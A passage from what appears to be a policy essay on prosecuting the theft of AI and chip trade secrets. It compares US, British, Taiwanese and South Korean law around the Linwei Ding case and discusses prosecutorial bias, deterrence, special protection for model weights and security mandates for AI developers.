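The British rule might even cover Asha. The Lords observed that permission to view data may not include permission to copy it, and Asha's employer forbade copying weights to personal devices. A British prosecutor could therefore argue that she had authority to open the file but not to copy it to her drive.

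Despite this breadth, British prosecutors bring only a few dozen cases a year under the Act, some of them against police officers who looked up records for private reasons. That is some evidence against the worst American fears, that large numbers of office workers would be prosecuted. But the low number depends on prosecutors' restraint, which Chief Judge Kozinski refused to rely on in *Nosal*.

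Britain also needs its computer crime law more than the United States does, because English courts do not treat information as property that can be stolen and Britain has no general crime of trade secret theft. The National Security Act 2023 made it an offence to obtain or disclose trade secrets, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, but only where the conduct is for a foreign power or the person intends to benefit one. A charge under that offence would have raised much the same difficulty as the espionage charges against Linwei Ding.

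### Foreign use instead of foreign benefit

Some want espionage to be easier to prove. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), published by the Washington research institute days after the jury convicted Ding, says that espionage prosecutions have often been less successful than others because intent to benefit Beijing is hard to prove. FDD hoped the case might offer a model for later ones. The judge's acquittal six months later strengthened the argument that the burden of proof is heavy, but it also meant the case could no longer serve as that model.

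Prosecutors in Taiwan have less to prove. Taiwan's National Security Act protects trade secrets in "national core key technologies", which the government lists. One offence covers people who take such secrets for a foreign state or for China. Another covers people who take them intending that someone will use them abroad, whether or not any government benefits. The first offence ordinarily carries five to twelve years in prison, and the second three to ten.

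Taiwanese prosecutors first used the Act against corporate espionage in the chip industry after a leak at TSMC, which makes advanced chips for companies such as Nvidia. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, had left TSMC for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which sells chipmaking equipment. Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft* reports that in August 2023 he met a former colleague in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters, where the colleague opened a file about the company's new 2-nanometre process. *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, reports that Chen photographed such files with his phone. He wanted to help his new employer win TSMC's business.

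| Defendant | What he did | Sentence | Would the CFAA cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chen Li-ming** | Photographed files that former colleagues opened for him | 10 years | Probably not, unless a colleague's access was unlawful |
| **Chen Wei-chieh** | Logged in as an unsuspecting colleague to a database closed to him, and photographed files | 6 years | Almost certainly |
| **Wu Ping-chun** | Opened files on his work laptop for Chen Li-ming | 3 years | No, if he was allowed to open them |
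| **Ko Yi-ping** | The same | 2 years | No, if he was allowed to open them |

Prosecutors sought 14 years for Chen Li-ming, according to Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Cracks Down on TSMC Tech Leak*. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the two longest-serving defendants' appeals on 30 July 2026.

If the victim had been an American chipmaker, a US court could probably have convicted all four men under § 1832. Injury might have been the hardest element to prove. According to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*, the court found that Chen Li-ming acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance", and a defence lawyer could argue that he wanted to sell TSMC better equipment, not harm it. Prosecutors would answer that he must have known TSMC would lose control of its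 secrets. An espionage charge under § 1831 would have had little chance of success, because helping a Japanese company is not the same as helping Japan's government.

The court also convicted the new employer, a subsidiary of Tokyo Electron. According to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, the court fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay the same amount, two-thirds of it to TSMC. Under Taiwanese law, an employer can avoid such a fine by showing that it did its best to prevent the offence. A similar American rule would give AI companies a strong reason to check what their new engineers bring with them. It would also worry any company that hires from its competitors, since American prosecutors must currently prove a company's guilt without such a rule.

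In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors brought their first case over core technology allegedly meant for China. They sought seven years in prison for a TSMC deputy manager accused of copying secrets without permission, according to CNA's *台積電副理涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 檢方起訴求刑7年* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* that four former employees face charges.

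South Korea goes further still. Its industrial technology statute also relies on a government list of core technologies, and anyone who leaks one abroad faces at least three years in prison. Prosecutors used to have to prove that the defendant's purpose was to have the technology used abroad. Since July 2025, they have only had to prove that the defendant knew it would be.

In February 2025, under the older rule, a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim to seven years for leaking memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. A US court could have convicted someone of the same conduct under § 1832 if the technology was secret. Prosecutors might also have tried § 1831, because local government investors had backed CXMT, but they would have had to prove that CXMT was a foreign instrumentality and that Kim intended or knew his theft would benefit it.

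Ding would have found Taiwan's foreign-use test much harder to defend against than § 1831. While the uploads continued, he had already taken a job in Beijing and was seeking Chinese investors. His dealings with the Chinese state came later. The Wire China reports that in November 2023 he told the head of his start-up programme that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise, would invest 10 million yuan if the programme's head took part. Prosecutors applying a foreign-use test would not have needed evidence of his dealings with the state.

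The objection to a foreign-use offence is that Ding went to prison without one. Section 1832 already covers theft for use abroad, and the sentencing guidelines already recommend a longer term when a defendant knows the secret will leave the country. A new offence would mainly add a higher maximum sentence and a harsher-sounding name. It would also punish an engineer more for taking designs to Tokyo than to a domestic rival, although the owner might lose just as much.

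A court can order a domestic rival to stop using stolen designs, but civil and criminal remedies often fall short when the beneficiaries are overseas, as Foley & Lardner point out. That difference justifies some extra punishment for sending secrets abroad, but not calling every such theft espionage. Congress could instead raise the maximum penalty under § 1832.

### Would prosecutors have charged Ding over another country?

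Making espionage easier to prove would give more power to prosecutors whom some already accuse of treating people with Chinese ties unfairly. Law360 reported that at a hearing on 8 April 2025, nine months before Ding's trial, Judge Vince Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country.

Much of the suspicion comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in 2018 to fight economic espionage. In many cases that had nothing to do with stolen technology, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding on grant forms, or accused visiting researchers of concealing military service on visa applications. Law360's *'Overheated'* reports that they indicted nearly two dozen academics. In July 2021 the department abruptly dropped its cases against the visiting researchers, after documents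 showed that some people at the FBI doubted whether the researchers had broken the law.

*MIT Technology Review* counted 77 China Initiative cases in 2021. Only about a quarter included charges under the EEA. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, which does not prove bias, since prosecutors looking for theft on behalf of China will tend to find people with connections there. The failed cases against academics are more troubling, because they suggest prosecutors sometimes treated a connection to China as a reason to look for a crime.

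The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no evidence that bias drove the department's decisions, but that the programme had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to create a similar programme, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

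The initiative also had successes, including the convictions of Xiaorong You, the chemist who stole trade secrets about drink-can coatings, and Yanjun Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer. The academics' cases are therefore a poor guide to how often prosecutors are wrong about trade secrets.

At Ding's trial, prosecutor Casey Boome told jurors, "It is not a crime to want to help China succeed," according to The Wire China. He said Ding's crime was taking technology that belonged to someone else and offering to help a foreign government build it.

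After the verdict, Ding argued that prosecutors had removed prospective jurors of Chinese descent because of their race. Lawyers can reject some jurors without giving a reason, but not on racial grounds. If a defendant plausibly claims that this happened, prosecutors must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it is the real one. Chhabria found the prosecutors' reasons credible and race-neutral, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026). His ruling carries some extra weight because he had already shown he was willing to question the government's motives. But judges rarely have direct evidence of why a lawyer rejected a juror, and Ding may raise the issue again on appeal.

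Challenging the decision to prosecute is even harder. A defendant must generally show that prosecutors did not charge similar people of a different background, and evidence about uncharged people is difficult to get. Haoyang Yu, a Chinese-born chip designer in Massachusetts, argued that the government had treated him much more harshly than it would have treated someone who was not ethnically Chinese. A jury had acquitted him of 20 counts and convicted him of one, over a microchip design belonging to his former employer, Analog Devices, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese American chip designer loses bid*. The First Circuit upheld his conviction.

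Other cases allow a rough test of Chhabria's remark. The same US attorney's office prosecuted Anthony Levandowski for taking Google's self-driving car files, in a case with no link to China. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that an Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal chip designs and was sentenced to time served. Prosecutors would therefore quite possibly have charged Ding with theft whatever country he had chosen. It is much less certain that they would have added seven espionage counts, on such thin evidence of intent, if he had sought customers among French public universities.

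The best defence of the department's focus on China is that much of the stolen technology goes there. The analyst William Hannas told GZERO Media, for *Chinese national charged with stealing Google's trade secrets*, that hundreds of known thefts have benefited China. This explains why many defendants have ties to China. But nobody has published a comparable count of the cases prosecutors declined, so it is unclear whether they treat similar thefts for other countries the same way.

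Unfair or careless prosecutions also do harm outside the courtroom. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72 percent said they did not feel safe there as academics. AI companies recruit from the same group. A policy that drove these researchers to work in China could give away more knowledge than it protected.

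### Longer sentences and deterrence

The simplest proposal is to punish thieves more severely. Ding was sentenced to 364 days in prison for taking designs for some of the world's most advanced data centres, while Chen Li-ming received ten years for photographing chip secrets. An engineer who expects to earn millions from a stolen design might think it is worth risking a year in prison.

Raising the EEA's maximum sentences would do little about this. Ding's sentence was far below the maximum, partly because prosecutors had trouble proving a financial loss. Congress would have more effect if it set a minimum sentence, as South Korea has, or asked the US Sentencing Commission to set a minimum offence level for stealing critical technology. Either change would lengthen sentences even when the owner still had its files and nobody had used the copies.

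A three-year minimum would give judges less freedom to sentence a hapless entrepreneur more lightly than a competent spy. Chhabria called Ding's theft "feeble", but the minimum would have required him to punish it as a more serious crime.

Officials often assume that such punishments deter people. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) reports that after the verdict, US Attorney Craig Missakian said the jury had "delivered a clear message", and a Google vice president used almost the same words. Neither offered evidence that anyone had changed their behaviour.

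Such evidence would be hard to find. Engineers who consider copying files and decide against it leave no record, and companies miss or conceal an unknown number of thefts. Prosecutions are also too few to compare theft rates before and after a change in the law. A rise in reported cases could mean more stealing or better detection.

Individual cases are weak evidence, but they do not suggest that prosecution deters insiders. Ding began uploading Google's files less than two years after a judge sentenced Levandowski to prison, although President Trump had pardoned Levandowski by then. Prosecutors allege that Samaneh Ghandali, another Google engineer, was sending files out of the company from 2021. OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in a conference room in the same month that Ding was sentenced.

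Ding seems to have known he was taking a risk. The Wire China reports that when a colleague in China praised their sales pitch, which boasted of Ding's work at Google, he replied, "I won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time now." He went back within weeks. This suggests he feared getting caught but underestimated the chance, so a longer maximum sentence might not have changed his mind.

Research on other crimes supports the same conclusion. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more reliably than the severity of punishment. Most of that research concerns crimes such as burglary and drunk driving, and engineers might weigh risks differently because they have more to lose from a conviction and probably more time to plan.

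Suppose investigators catch one thief in ten, who then serves 12 months. Thieves would serve an average of 1.2 months each. Doubling either the sentence or the detection rate would raise that average to 2.4 months. But better detection also lets a company stop the copying sooner, while a longer sentence doesn't help it recover the file.

### Special status for model weights

Trade secret law treats stolen weights as a loss to their owner. People who want a special law for frontier weights, meaning those of the most capable models, are more worried about harm to the public. Someone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can remove its safeguards, and the resulting harm may be unrelated to the developer's lost sales.

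The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who wilfully sent such weights abroad without a required licence could have faced up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors would not have had to prove that the weights were a trade secret or that the sender wanted money. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

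An export rule would not have covered someone who posted weights on an American server without being paid, unless prosecutors could show that the posting was an export. Congress could close that gap by making it a crime to knowingly copy or release an unpublished frontier model's weights without the developer's permission. The new offence could omit the EEA's requirement of an intended economic benefit, which was probably the largest obstacle to charging whoever leaked LLaMA.

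Such an offence would be difficult to draft well. A threshold based on training computation would go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. Officials could instead keep an updated list of covered models, which would be more accurate, but defendants would need fair warning of what was on it. The law would also need exceptions for whistleblowers and for people who copy weights that a developer has chosen to publish.

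*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the US House of Representatives, defines an AI model as the set of parameter values or weights that turn input data into predictions. Such a definition could help a court identify what someone stole, but it does not create an offence by itself.

The main bill with "model theft" in its title, US Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), primarily targets foreign companies that send a model large numbers of questions and train a competing model on the answers, rather than insiders. Its opening statement does mention the unauthorised acquisition of weights. The bill would have the State Department identify these companies on a public list and make them eligible for trade restrictions and sanctions that block their assets, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*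 (2026), which supports the bill. A House committee approved it 43–0 in April 2026. PolicyRisk describes a Senate bill, S. 5252, with similar sanctions.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls the House bill a strong starting point but wants it narrowed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. Training one model on another's answers is a common technique, and only some uses of it are theft in any ordinary sense.

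Neither bill would make it easier to convict an insider who copied weights for an American competitor. A foreign company that paid an insider for weights might face a greater risk of sanctions, if officials decided that buying stolen weights counted as extracting a model's capabilities. Officials can already sanction companies over stolen trade secrets under the 2022 law they used against Ding's start-up.

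### Requiring companies to prevent theft

Imprisoning a thief does not make a copied file secret again, so some reformers would rather regulate the companies that hold the secrets. Google missed most of Ding's uploads for more than a year, and a law requiring companies to restrict and monitor access more carefully might have stopped him in the first week.

California has taken a small step in this direction. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not set a minimum standard of security, so a developer could comply by describing modest safeguards and following them.

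Federal proposals have mostly offered AI developers help instead of imposing duties on them. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that agencies work with developers to protect their technology from threats including insiders. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill from June 2025, would have the National Security Agency write a playbook for defending advanced AI against theft.

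The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, another 2025 bill, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would bar companies from punishing staff who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would also protect staff who report serious dangers to the public, even if the company had broken no law. The EEA's immunity for reporting crimes does not clearly cover such reports. But the bill would not protect staff from prosecution, so an employee who copied confidential files to support a report would still need the EEA's immunity or a good defence.

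Companies reply that they already have every reason to protect files that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. Trade secret law adds to that incentive because it protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. But if a dangerous model is stolen, the developer bears only part of the harm, so it may spend less on security than the public would want. That is a good argument for a legal minimum standard of security, at least for the most capable models.

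Stricter security also burdens honest employees. Engineers work more slowly when they need approval to open files, and software that monitors for theft also tracks people doing nothing wrong. A company under pressure to prevent foreign espionage might quietly stop giving Chinese-born engineers access to its best work. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, but an engineer left off a list of ten people with access to the weights may never find out why. A legal minimum for security would be fairer if it focused on controls that apply to everyone, such as keeping weights on servers from which no single employee can download them.
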